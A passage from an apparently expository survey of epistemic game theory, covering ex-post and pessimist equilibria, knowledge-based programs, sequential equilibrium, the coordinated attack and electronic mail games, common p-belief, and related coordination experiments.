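A set of strategies is a maximal equilibrium exactly when it gives a Nash equilibrium in every state. Suppose a player could turn a loss into a win in some state by revealing something else. If it revealed that throughout its class, the new list would have a win where the old one had a loss. The maximal rule counts this as an improvement, even if the change causes losses in every other state of the class. Conversely, an improvement under the maximal rule requires a gain in at least one state.

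A maximal equilibrium is therefore an ex-post equilibrium, like the eight in Ann and Bill's first game. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) defines ex-post equilibrium for games whose players have types but no probabilities over them, so the concept applies even if the players' beliefs conflict. A maximal equilibrium is also an equilibrium under the other three rules, because a player cannot raise its best entry, its worst entry or its number of wins without gaining in some state.

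Economists reach a similar requirement when they study how to design mechanisms. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) considers a designer who does not know the prior that the agents share. It calls a mechanism "robustly truthful" if telling the truth is an equilibrium under every prior the designer thinks possible. If the designer cannot exclude any prior, truth-telling has to be an ex-post equilibrium, because an agent that would gain by lying in just one state would also gain on average under a prior that makes that state nearly certain.

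Some games with no ex-post equilibrium gain one if the players can randomise. Odd and Even, for example, could randomise evenly, whatever their pennies show. But *A Primer on Strategic Games* has an example in which randomising doesn't help. The game has four states, each with exactly one equilibrium, and no uniform strategies produce the right equilibrium in every state.

### When equilibria exist and how hard they are to find

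Van Ditmarsch and Simon prove that equilibria exist for some goals of the form "I know that ...". A player with such a goal can tell after the game whether it has won, so it does not need an oracle. The result depends on which of four kinds of claim the rest of the goal contains:

- that someone knows a fact observed by another player
- that someone does not know such a fact
- that someone knows one of the player's own facts
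- that someone does not know one of the player's own facts

Mentioning a fact on its own counts as a claim that someone knows it. If no player's goal contains all four kinds of claim, the game has an optimist equilibrium and a pessimist equilibrium. If no goal contains more than two kinds, it also has a maximal equilibrium. For example, if a bank wants a customer but not an eavesdropper to know a code, its goal contains only the last two kinds.

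With three kinds, a maximal equilibrium may not exist. In one example, the second player must show the first player one of two facts. A third fact, which only the second player can see, determines which one. The first player wins by revealing its own fact if it is shown one of the two, and by hiding it if it is shown the other. Because the players move at the same time, the first player cannot know whether to reveal its fact or hide it.

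Odd's and Even's goals concern only who knows whether a fact is true, and van Ditmarsch and Simon call such games "knowing-whether" games. The outcome depends only on who reveals what, so these games closely match ordinary Boolean games, in which each player sets some true-or-false variables and has a goal stated in terms of all the variables. "Even knows how Odd's penny landed" becomes a variable that Odd sets to true by showing the penny. The knowing-whether game has a maximal equilibrium exactly when the resulting Boolean game has a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises. A different translation turns any Boolean game into a knowing-whether game, and the same equivalence holds.

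The match also makes the computations easier.

| Goals | Checking a proposed maximal equilibrium | Deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Any statement about knowledge** | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| **Knowing-whether only** | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The results in the lower row are the same as for Boolean games. The problems in the upper row are harder because a game's description lists facts rather than states, and k facts produce 2^k states, so thirty facts produce more than a billion. A strategy may need a separate entry for each combination of facts its player observes, and no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every such game whether a maximal equilibrium exists. For the optimist and pessimist rules, van Ditmarsch and Simon show that the problems are no harder than those in the upper row, but leave open whether they are as hard.

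### Choosing a rule without a prior

Designers often have good reasons not to assume probabilities. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) considers software agents that trade on people's behalf. A designer may know that a buyer values an item at between two amounts but have no basis for saying which values in that range are more likely. Some recent work on AI agents still assumes probabilities. For example, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) uses a Bayesian equilibrium but lets each agent have its own subjective beliefs.

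Without probabilities, an equilibrium may mean very little. Van Ditmarsch and Simon prove that every two-player knowing-whether game has a pessimist equilibrium. Their proof generalises the trick with the pennies. A player that observes m facts has 2^m classes and 2^m possible revelations, so it can make a different revelation in each class and use them all. If the opponent has no move that wins against every revelation, each of the opponent's moves then loses in some state. When both players do this, neither can improve its worst outcome, and they are in equilibrium only because neither can be sure of winning. The proof does not extend to larger groups, and van Ditmarsch and Simon give an eight-player game with no pessimist equilibrium.

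In *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, Nehama (2016) calculated how common such equilibria can be. Two people want to meet at one of four places along a street, and each prefers a place near their own starting point, which the other doesn't know. If one person's choice depends on where they start, the other cannot be sure of meeting them anywhere, so under the pessimist rule every place is equally good for the other, including places where the first person never goes. Only 4 of a person's 256 strategies, or 1 in 64, lead to the same place from every starting point. So at least (63/64)², or about 97%, of all pairs of strategies are equilibria. With n people, m places and at least t starting points each, the share is more than (1 − 1/m^(t−1))^n.

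Nehama's remedy is to compare worst outcomes first and break ties by the best outcome. For Tony and Maria, this reduces the sixteen pessimist equilibria to the six in bold. Counting wins, as the realist rule does, would also break ties. But it gives every state equal weight, so the result can change when an irrelevant detail splits one state into two, and Nehama rejects any rule with this problem. Nehama's own rule avoids it, but some games have no equilibrium under that rule, even when players can randomise.

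Hyafil and Boutilier have each agent minimise its greatest possible regret. An agent's regret in a state is how much more it could have scored there by acting differently, given what the others did. This requirement is weaker than ex-post equilibrium, in which no agent has any regret in any state. Hyafil and Boutilier prove that every finite game has an equilibrium that meets this weaker requirement if agents can randomise.

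A designer without a defensible prior can therefore look first for an ex-post equilibrium, which remains an equilibrium whatever the probabilities are. If there are only pessimist equilibria, their usefulness depends on the players' lists. A player whose list contains only wins is guaranteed to win and has a reason to keep to its strategy. If every list available to a player contains a loss, the pessimist rule gives it no reason to prefer one action to another, so the designer cannot use the equilibrium to predict what that player will do.

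## One decision rule that yields the standard equilibria

Every equilibrium discussed so far requires that no agent would want to change its strategy, given what it can tell about the state. In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs*, Halpern and Moses turn this requirement into a rule that each agent follows. If all agents follow it, they reach one of the standard equilibria of game theory, and which one depends on their beliefs about each other. The rule is a knowledge-based program with two versions, one for games in which everyone moves once at the same time and one for longer games.

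### Local states, protocols, runs and contexts

The definitions come from the study of distributed computer systems. An agent's local state is all the information it has at one moment. In the warehouse, robot A's local state includes its sensor reading and can also include the strategy A is about to use. A global state consists of one local state for each agent. An agent cannot tell apart two moments at which its local state is the same, so each local state corresponds to an equivalence class of moments.

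A protocol is a function from local states to actions, which makes it a uniform strategy. A run is one complete execution of the system, a sequence of global states over time. The context is the setting in which the agents run their protocols. It specifies the possible initial global states and the probability each agent assigns to each one. If the agents exchange messages, it also specifies how fast and reliable delivery is.

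Protocols and a context together generate a set of runs. The answer to a test such as "do you know that the message arrived?" depends on which runs are possible. A protocol implements a knowledge-based program if it does what the program prescribes when we evaluate the tests in the runs that the protocol generates. We ignore runs with probability 0.

### The rule for games with one move

For each strategy S available to agent i, the rule is: if you believe that you are about to perform S, and that you would do no better with any other strategy, then perform S. In symbols:

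if B_i( do_i(S) ∧ ∀x [ EU_i = x ⇒ for every S′: do_i(S′) □→ EU_i ≤ x ] ) then S

B_i means that agent i gives the statement in brackets probability 1. The statement do_i(S) means that i is about to perform S, and EU_i is i's expected score. The counterfactual φ □→ ψ means "if φ were true, ψ would be true".

The rule needs a counterfactual because the agent compares the strategy it is about to use with strategies it will not use. In standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. A robot about to go north could then truthfully say "if I go south, I will score nothing", whatever it would actually score there, and every strategy would pass the test. The counterfactual refers instead to the run in which agent i uses S′ and all the others do what they were going to do anyway. The agents' protocols may never produce such a run, so Halpern and Moses add every run that some protocol could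 produce and give the added runs probability 0. As a result, an agent can still believe, but no longer know, that everyone will follow the protocol.

The rule assumes that the agent has already chosen a strategy, so it can confirm a good strategy but doesn't help the agent find one. *A Procedural Characterization of Solution Concepts in Games* (Halpern and Moses, 2014) describes a later version of the rule as giving the players a last-minute chance to change their minds, which none of them has a reason to take. This version uses a single program for short and long games, and an agent whose intended action fails the test does nothing.

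### Two robots and two loading bays

Suppose the two robots must take a crate to the same loading bay. Each scores 2 if both go to the north bay, 1 if both go to the south bay, and 0 if they go to different bays. Each robot's initial local state records the bay it is about to go to, and its protocol is to go there. The table shows a robot's expected score if it keeps to its choice and if it switches, under five common priors.

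| Common prior | About to go north: keep, switch | About to go south: keep, switch | Implements the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both certain to go north** | 2, 0 | does not occur | yes |
| **Both certain to go south** | does not occur | 1, 0 | yes |
| **Each goes north with probability 1/3, independently** | 2/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 2/3 | yes |
| **Each goes north with probability 1/2, independently** | 1, 1/2 | 1/2, 1 | no |
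| **A fair coin sends both north or both south** | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | yes |

The first three rows are the game's three Nash equilibria. Halpern and Moses prove that, in general, a joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it corresponds to a common prior under which the agents' choices are independent and the protocol implements the rule. Independence means that an agent learns nothing about the others' choices from its own. The south bay satisfies the rule even though both robots would prefer the north, because neither can gain by switching alone.

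In the last row the choices are not independent, since a robot that is about to go north is certain that the other is too. If we keep the common prior but drop independence, the rule yields correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974. For example, a mediator could pick a joint strategy at random and tell each player only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying.

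A mediator can sometimes give players a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. In another example from Halpern and Moses, Alice and Bob can each give way or push ahead. Both get 3 if both give way, and both get 0 if both push. If only one pushes, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player pushes and the other gives way. In the third, both randomise evenly and expect 2 each. Suppose a mediator chooses with equal probability between "both give way", "only Alice pushes" and "only Bob pushes", and tells each player only their own part. If Alice is told to give way, she thinks Bob is equally likely to give way or push, so she expects 2 whatever she does. If she is told to push, she knows that Bob will give way, so pushing gets her 4 instead of 3. The same is true of Bob, so both obey and expect 8/3 each. Their expected total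 of 16/3 is more than the 5 they get when only one pushes, or the 4 they expect when both randomise.

If the agents' priors may differ, the rule yields rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some beliefs about the others' strategies, where those strategies are themselves best responses to some beliefs, and so on. Suppose robot A is certain that both robots will go north, and robot B is certain that both will go south. Both choices are rationalizable, so A goes north, B goes south and neither scores anything.

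With a common prior, the robots cannot miss each other this reliably. A robot about to go south passes the test only if the other is at least twice as likely to be going south as north. A robot about to go north passes only if the other is at least half as likely to be going north as south. Together, these conditions mean that the robots go to different bays at most 4/9 of the time, the same rate as in the randomised Nash equilibrium.

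The rule does not depend on probabilities either. Halpern and Moses report that a different interpretation of "expected score" yields the regret-minimising equilibria of Hyafil and Boutilier, as well as equilibria in which players compare worst outcomes.

### Threats that nobody tests

In longer games, agents choose one move at a time, so the second version of the rule applies to individual moves. Under it, an agent makes a move if it believes that it is about to make that move and that no other move now available would do better. The counterfactual changes only that move and leaves the rest of the agent's protocol unchanged.

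This version yields sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982 to exclude Nash equilibria that depend on empty threats. Suppose robot A can stay out of an aisle, which gives A 1 and B 3, or enter it. If A enters, B can back off, which gives each of them 2, or block the aisle, which gives both 0. One Nash equilibrium is for A to stay out and B to plan to block. B's plan doesn't lower its payoff because A never enters, but if A did enter, B would do better to back off. In a sequential equilibrium, every agent's strategy must be a best response at every information set, including those that the agents never reach. The only sequential equilibrium in this example is for A to enter and B to back off.

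A rule that tests beliefs cannot easily meet this requirement, because B's beliefs after an event of probability 0 are undefined. Halpern and Moses solve the problem with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. They give every initial state a positive probability, which may be infinitesimal. B then has well-defined beliefs about what to do if A enters, and blocking fails the test. The agents ignore infinitesimal differences in their expected scores. If they counted these differences, the rule would yield a stricter concept, perfect equilibrium, in which strategies must remain optimal when players occasionally make mistakes.

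### An agent that forgets what it saw

The result on sequential equilibrium assumes that agents have perfect recall and that each agent knows exactly what its information set shows. Halpern and Moses use a game by Piccione and Rubinstein to show how the second assumption can fail. A fair coin comes up left or right, and the only player sees the result. The player can stop and receive 2, or continue. A player who continues forgets the result and has to choose left or right, with the following payoffs.

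| | Choose left | Choose right |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin came up left** | 3 | −6 |
| **Coin came up right** | −2 | 4 |

The best strategy is to stop if the coin comes up left, and to continue and then choose right if it comes up right. Its payoff is 2 or 4, an average of 3. The mirror-image strategy is to continue and then choose left if the coin comes up left, and to stop if it comes up right. Its average payoff is 2.5.

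If the coin comes up left, the best strategy yields only 2, while the mirror-image strategy would yield 3, so the player wants to switch. A player who switches whenever the coin comes up left averages 3.5, more than any single strategy can achieve. This player chooses left after one result and right after the other, even though the two decision points belong to the same information set.

To do this, the player must remember which strategy is in use. It continues with the original strategy only after right and with the mirror-image strategy only after left, so it can infer how the coin landed. The player therefore knows where it is, even though the information set implies that it does not. Halpern suggested in 1997 that the game tree should describe only the structure of the game, and local states should describe what the player knows. If the local state includes the current strategy, the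 player has two local states where the tree shows one information set, and an ordinary protocol can choose differently in each.

With perfect recall, the player wouldn't need to remember its strategy, because it could work out the best one again at each step. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) shows that this can fail for a forgetful player if two strategies are equally good. If we replace the −2 and 4 in the table with −6 and 3, both strategies average 2.5. A player that will forget which one it chose won't be able to tell whether to go left or right, so it might prudently stop at the start for a payoff of 2.

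Under the usual definition, the original game has no sequential equilibrium, because no single strategy seems best after both outcomes of the coin toss. Halpern and Pass propose a definition in which the player commits to a strategy in advance and compares only strategies that respect the information sets. Under this definition, the strategy with an average payoff of 3 remains optimal.

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, defend the idea that a player might forget the facts but remember what to do. They compare such a player to an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send the order to fire. They doubt that game theory can determine in general which model of memory is correct. The designer of a software agent can settle the question by checking what the agent stores between steps.

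### Programs with no implementation, one or several

A knowledge-based program is circular. Its tests depend on which runs are possible, the possible runs depend on what the agents do, and what the agents do depends on the tests. There may be zero, one, or several protocols that satisfy all three dependencies.

*Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2004) gives an example of a knowledge-based program with no implementation. A sender has to get one bit to a receiver over a line that delivers every message after exactly five rounds. If the sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement, it sends the bit ten times. If it stops as soon as it knows the bit has arrived, it sends the bit five times. Since one message is enough, it seems natural to write this program: "If you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing; otherwise,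 send it."

But a sender that is going to send the bit knows that it will arrive, so the program tells it not to send, while a sender that is never going to send the bit knows that it won't arrive, so the program tells it to send. No protocol is therefore consistent with the program. Halpern and Moses included the program in a draft of a 1995 textbook they wrote with two colleagues, and they took several months to notice the problem. They can avoid it by using a counterfactual, so that the sender does nothing if it believes that the receiver would eventually get the bit even if the sender did not send it now. The sender then sends exactly one message.

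Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)*, discuss a small program with two implementations. A variable x starts at 0, and an agent can change it but cannot see it or tell whether it has already acted. The program has two instructions:

- If you know that x is not 1, set x to 3.
- If you know that x is not 3, set x to 1.

If x can become 1 but not 3, the agent knows that x is not 3 but doesn't know that it is not 1. It therefore follows only the second instruction, so x can become 1 but not 3, as assumed. The opposite assumption, that x can become 3 but not 1, is just as consistent. The other two possibilities contradict themselves. If x could become neither, the agent would know both facts and could set x to either value. If x could become both, the agent would know neither fact and could not change x.

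A variant has only one implementation. The agent may now set x to 1 unconditionally, and if it knows that x is not 3, it sets x to 2. The instruction to set x to 3 stays the same. Since x can always become 1, the agent never knows that x is not 1, so x never becomes 3. The agent therefore knows that x is not 3, and x can also become 2.

If every agent can always tell the time from its local state, any two implementations of a program whose tests concern only the past and present behave the same way, because we can work out what the agents know and do one step at a time. The equilibrium rule tests what the agents are about to do, so its implementations can behave differently. For example, the two robots can implement it by both going north or by both going south.

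A knowledge-based program can therefore be an incomplete specification. Two companies could each implement the rule correctly, one with robots that always go north and the other with robots that always go south. A robot from one would then never meet a robot from the other. Someone who designs a whole team can choose one implementation for all its members, but separate designers need to agree on one.

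Designers also have to find an implementation. *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine Failures* (2017) describes a trial-and-error method. The designer replaces each test of knowledge with a guess at a concrete condition on what the agent can observe. A model checker then tests whether the condition holds exactly when the agent has that knowledge. If it doesn't, the designer revises the guess and tries again. This finds one implementation, but showing that there are no others takes a separate argument. Knapp and colleagues instead calculate which states the program must be able to reach and which it cannot. In their program with two implementations, the values 1 and 3 remain undecided, which alerts the designer to the ambiguity.

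### What players need to know about each other

When all agents follow the equilibrium rule, it is common knowledge that they are rational, meaning that each does what is best given its beliefs. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common knowledge of rationality is neither sufficient nor necessary for a Nash equilibrium. The robots with different priors show that it is not sufficient, since they are rational and still go to different bays.

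In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) looked for conditions that are as weak as possible but still sufficient for Nash equilibrium. If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows directly from the definition and doesn't require any player to know that the others are rational.

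Their example uses the same payoffs as the loading bays. In robot terms, both robots go south, and each is certain that the other will. But robot A thinks there is an even chance that B is of a type that goes south despite believing that A is equally likely to go north or south. That type would be irrational, because it would expect a payoff of 1/2 from going south and 1 from going north. A therefore doesn't know that B is rational, yet the robots are in a Nash equilibrium.

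Players often don't know what the others will do, only how likely each option is. Aumann and Brandenburger call these probabilities conjectures, and treat a mixed strategy as a conjecture about a player rather than as that player's deliberate randomising. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture. For example, if B thinks A might go north, and knows A's payoffs, A's conjecture and that A is rational, then going north must be a best response to A's conjecture. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other might take.

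With three or more players, A and B may have different conjectures about C. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore also assume a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. In the context that gives Nash equilibrium under the equilibrium rule, both conditions hold automatically. An agent learns nothing about the others' choices from its own, so its conjecture is the same in every state and is therefore common knowledge.

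Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, drop the requirement that players know each other to be rational. They consider methods that pick out a set of plausible actions for each player, both in a given game and in every smaller game that results from removing actions. They impose two conditions:

- **Rationality:** a single belief about the opponent must make all of a player's plausible actions best responses.
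- **Inheritance:** plausible actions must remain plausible after the removal of implausible ones.

Suppose we remove only B's implausible actions. By inheritance, A's plausible actions are still plausible, so by rationality they are all best responses to one belief about B's remaining actions. Similarly, if we remove only A's implausible actions, B's plausible actions are all best responses to one belief about A's remaining actions. Each belief assigns positive probability only to best responses to the other, so the two beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. If each plausible action could be a best response to a different belief, inheritance and rationality would guarantee only rationalizability.

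In almost all two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, exactly one method meets both conditions. It selects the actions that the players use with positive probability in the game's only Nash equilibrium, but does not determine how often they should use them. Both players must still share the assumption that plausible actions stay plausible when implausible ones are removed.

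The conditions don't help the robots choose a loading bay. In Brandl and Brandt's example, which has the same payoffs, three methods meet both conditions. One selects only north, another selects only south, and the third selects both bays for both robots. They conclude that the choice between equilibria is a matter of convention. In some games where interests are not directly opposed, no method meets both conditions, even though the game has only one Nash equilibrium. The argument also applies only to two players, because two players may disagree about what a third will do, as Aumann and Brandenburger found.

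## Coordinating through unreliable messages and partial views

Aumann and Brandenburger showed that two players can reach a Nash equilibrium without common knowledge of each other's rationality or plans. But when agents have to switch together from a safe action to a risky one, even many levels of knowledge about knowledge may not be enough. The classic example is the coordinated attack problem, which *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) traces to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. If both attack at once they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture him.

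Suppose General A proposes an attack at dawn and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know this, so General B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm that, and so on. No number of messages is enough. Suppose some number were, and consider the smallest. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general may ever attack alone, the receiver must attack even if the message didn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so the number wasn't the smallest, a contradiction.

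Halpern and Moses prove that generals who are guaranteed to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack. They also prove that if any message may go missing, messages cannot create common knowledge that would not have existed without them, so the only safe plan is never to attack.

These generals accept no risk. If they accepted a 10% chance of attacking alone, and messengers got through 90% of the time, one message would be enough. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that coordination can fail even when players accept risks and maximise their expected payoffs.

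### The electronic mail game

Two robots can each stay at their usual work or go to lift a crate that may not be there. They score as follows.

| | Both stay | Only one lifts | Both lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No crate** | 2 each | −3 for the lifter, 0 for the other | 0 each |
| **Crate** | 0 each | −3 for the lifter, 0 for the other | 2 each |

In the general game, the gain is M instead of 2 and the loss is L instead of 3, with L greater than M. A crate is the less likely case, and we can give it probability 0.49, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

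Only robot A can see whether there is a crate. If there is one, A's computer automatically sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes missing. Each message goes missing with probability ε, say 0.1. When the exchange stops, each robot sees only the number of messages its own computer has sent, and this number is the robot's type.

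| A's counter | B's counter | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | there is no crate | 0.51 |
| **1** | 0 | A's first message went missing | 0.049 |
| **1** | 1 | B's first confirmation went missing | 0.0441 |
| **2** | 1 | A's second message went missing | 0.0397 |

The table continues without end. Each robot's counter determines its equivalence classes. For example, if A's counter shows 1, A cannot tell the second row from the third.

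A robot that has sent a message and heard nothing back has two explanations. Its own message may have gone missing, which has probability ε, or the message may have arrived and the reply gone missing, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that its own message went missing is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε)

which is about 0.53 when ε is 0.1. It is always more than one half, because the robot's own message had to survive before there could be a reply to lose. It is also the same whether the counter shows 1 or 17.

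Suppose A stays when there is no crate, which is never worse for A than lifting. If B's counter shows 0, B is about 91% sure that there is no crate and that A will stay, so B should stay too. If A's counter shows 1, A knows that there is a crate, but there is a 0.53 probability that B's counter shows 0 and B stays. Even if B lifts whenever its counter is above 0, A would average 0.47 × 2 − 0.53 × 3, or about −0.6, by lifting. Staying gives 0, so A stays.

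The same calculation applies when B's counter shows 1. B gives probability 0.53 to A's counter still showing 1, in which case A stays, so B stays too. The argument repeats for each higher counter reading, so both robots stay however many confirmations arrive, and both score 0 even when they both know there is a crate. Lifting whatever they see is also an equilibrium, but the robots then lose the payoff from staying when there is no crate, which is the more likely case.

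If ε were 0, the exchange would never end, the crate would be common knowledge, and lifting together would be an equilibrium. Lifting together is no longer an equilibrium even at a loss rate of one in a million. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this a sharp discontinuity between common knowledge and knowledge to any finite depth.

### Approximate common knowledge

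A robot that knows there is a crate should lift if it believes the other robot will lift with probability at least L/(L + M), which is 0.6 here. The result depends on this threshold. If a robot that lifted alone lost only 1, the threshold would be 1/3, and a robot that had sent one message would be confident enough to lift, provided the other would do the same. Rubinstein assumes that L is greater than M, which keeps the threshold above one half, while a robot's confidence that its last message arrived is always below one half.

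Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, showed how to measure how close agents are to common knowledge. They call an event p-evident if, whenever it is true, every agent gives it probability at least p. A statement is common p-belief in a state if some p-evident event is true there and, whenever that event is true, every agent gives the statement probability at least p. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

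Suppose A's computer sends its one message and B's computer sends no confirmation. When there is a crate and the message arrives, B is certain that both are true, and A gives this probability 0.9. The presence of the crate is therefore common 0.9-belief, well above the threshold, and it is an equilibrium for A to lift when there is a crate and for B to lift on receiving the message.

With unlimited confirmations, the crate's presence is never common p-belief for any p above 0.47. In any state with a crate, one of the robots assigns a probability of more than one half to the state one row higher in the table. If an event containing that state is p-evident for some p above 0.47, it must therefore also contain the higher row, and so on up to the top row, where there is no crate. Each delivered message adds a level of knowledge, but the degree of common belief stays at 0.47.

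More confirmations can therefore make coordination less likely. If the robots can send only A's message and B's confirmation, A stays unless the confirmation arrives, for the same reason as before. B can lift once it receives A's message, because it is 90% sure that its confirmation will get through. The robots lift together only if both messages arrive. The same reasoning gives the best equilibrium for any limit on the number of messages.

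| Most messages allowed | Chance that both lift when there is a crate |
|---|---|
| **1** | 90% |
| **2** | 81% |
| **3** | 73% |
| **10** | 35% |
| **No limit** | 0% |

Sending copies has the opposite effect. If A's computer sends three copies of the first message and asks for no confirmation, and each copy is lost or delivered independently, at least one arrives 99.9% of the time. The robots can then lift together almost every time there is a crate. This takes the same number of messages as the protocol that succeeds 73% of the time, though it would still not satisfy the generals, who accept no risk.

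Other changes to the protocol have mixed effects. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players, so neither depends on a reply from the other. A player who hears from the mediator can be fairly confident that the other has too, and they can coordinate if few enough messages are lost. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, let players decide whether to send messages, each of which lowers the sender's payoff. In one equilibrium, the players use a single message and coordinate whenever it arrives, but in another they ignore all messages. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing, and with more than two players if they meet publicly but never all at once. According to *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* (2015),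 however, larger groups can also have equilibria in which players require only a few of the available confirmations.

### Players who do not complete the induction

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that a player whose screen showed 17 would still choose the safe action. Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, explain this intuition by what players know about each other's rationality. Each step of the induction requires one more level of this knowledge. For B to predict what A does when A's counter shows 1, B must know that A is rational and that A expects B to have reasoned correctly at 0. If players have only a few levels of this knowledge, the induction stops after a few steps, and players with higher numbers may lift.

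Takamiya and Tanaka prove that rational players can coordinate on the risky action only if they have more levels of mutual knowledge about the payoffs than about each other's rationality. In some models this condition is also sufficient. Two rational agents whose designers make their rationality common knowledge would therefore do worse here than two who are less sure of each other's rationality.

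The experimental evidence is mixed. *An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission* (Kawagoe and Takizawa, 2012) tested several versions of the mail game in a laboratory. It found little support for Binmore and Samuelson's prediction that players would pay attention to messages if sending them was voluntary or costly, and some of its results contradicted that prediction.

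*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) describes a similar chain of uncertainty that arises without messages. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They do best if they meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office. They incur a large penalty if they choose different places. Someone who arrives at 8:50 cannot rule out that the other will arrive at 9:00, someone who arrives at 8:40 cannot rule out 8:50, and so on. The only strategy that never risks a mismatch is for both to always go to the office.

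Almost none of the experiment's 802 participants played this way. They chose the canteen about 90% of the time at 8:40 and about half the time at 8:50. In the main group, who played up to ten rounds for money, the average player kept $2.36 of an initial $10. Two players who always chose the office with full confidence would each have kept $9.80. Players did not switch to the safe strategy as they gained experience.

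Going to the canteen at 8:30 was not necessarily a mistake, because the players could not agree on a strategy beforehand, and someone who expects a colleague to be in the canteen should go there too. Pairs who both arrived before 8:50 met there more than 80% of the time, while almost half of the pairs in which someone arrived at 8:50 failed to coordinate. But when players were asked afterwards what time they could have agreed on as safe, fewer than 4% answered that there was no such time, which suggests a real misunderstanding.

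Confirmations helped in a different game. In *You better play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013), 90 students played in pairs, each choosing a number from 1 to 7. Both players did best if both chose 7, but a player who chose a higher number than their partner lost money. After three practice rounds, some groups received advice to choose 7.

| How players received the advice | Pairs in which both chose 7 |
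|---|---|
| **No advice** | 13.8% |
| **Privately, on screen** | 27.3% |
| **Read aloud to everyone** | 28.8% |
| **On screen, then sent to the partner, who confirmed it** | 52% |

The experimenter read the advice aloud only once, while the screens repeated it every round, so repetition may explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because 80% of players who exchanged confirmations chose 7 in the first round with advice, compared with 60% of those who heard it read aloud. Sending the advice to a partner may also have felt like making an agreement. So people can benefit from confirmations that would not help agents who carry the induction through, although the canteen players lost heavily by stopping the induction early.

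### An alarm clock that one agent sets and the other sees

Common knowledge can also fail when no message goes missing, because two agents observe different parts of the same event. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) gives an example with a human, an AI assistant and an alarm clock. The clock has a "reset" button, which turns the alarm off, and a "toggle" button, which switches it between on and off. The clock has no indicator light, and the human may have pressed something while asleep, so in the morning the human doesn't know whether the alarm is on. The AI can see whether the alarm is on and when the human presses a button, but not which button.

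Suppose the alarm is off in the morning and the human presses reset. The human knows the alarm is off because reset always turns it off, and the AI can see that it is off. To check whether this is common knowledge, we list a chain of possible histories in the next table, one per row. The last column names the agent that cannot tell that history from the one in the row below.

| Alarm at first | Button | Alarm afterwards | Cannot tell it from the next row |
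|---|---|---|---|
| **Off** | reset | off | human |
| **On** | reset | off | AI |
| **On** | toggle | off | human |
| **Off** | toggle | on | |

The human cannot rule out that the alarm was on at first. If it was, the AI saw it go off but cannot tell whether the human pressed reset or toggle. A human who pressed toggle without knowing the first state would not know whether the alarm was now on. These three uncertainties link the actual history to one in which the alarm is on. Everyone knows that the alarm is off, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but the human does not know that the AI knows that the human knows it.

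A second press of reset makes the chain longer.

| Alarm at first | Buttons | What the AI sees | Cannot tell it from the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off** | reset, reset | off, off, off | human |
| **On** | reset, reset | on, off, off | AI |
| **On** | toggle, reset | on, off, off | human |
| **Off** | toggle, reset | off, on, off | AI |
| **Off** | toggle, toggle | off, on, off | human |
| **On** | toggle, toggle | on, off, on | |

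There are now five links, so four levels of knowledge hold and the fifth fails. Farestam and Gurov prove that if the alarm was off at first, 2n levels hold after n presses of reset and the next level fails. If the alarm was on at first, the actual history is the second row, which is one link closer to the end, so one level fewer holds.

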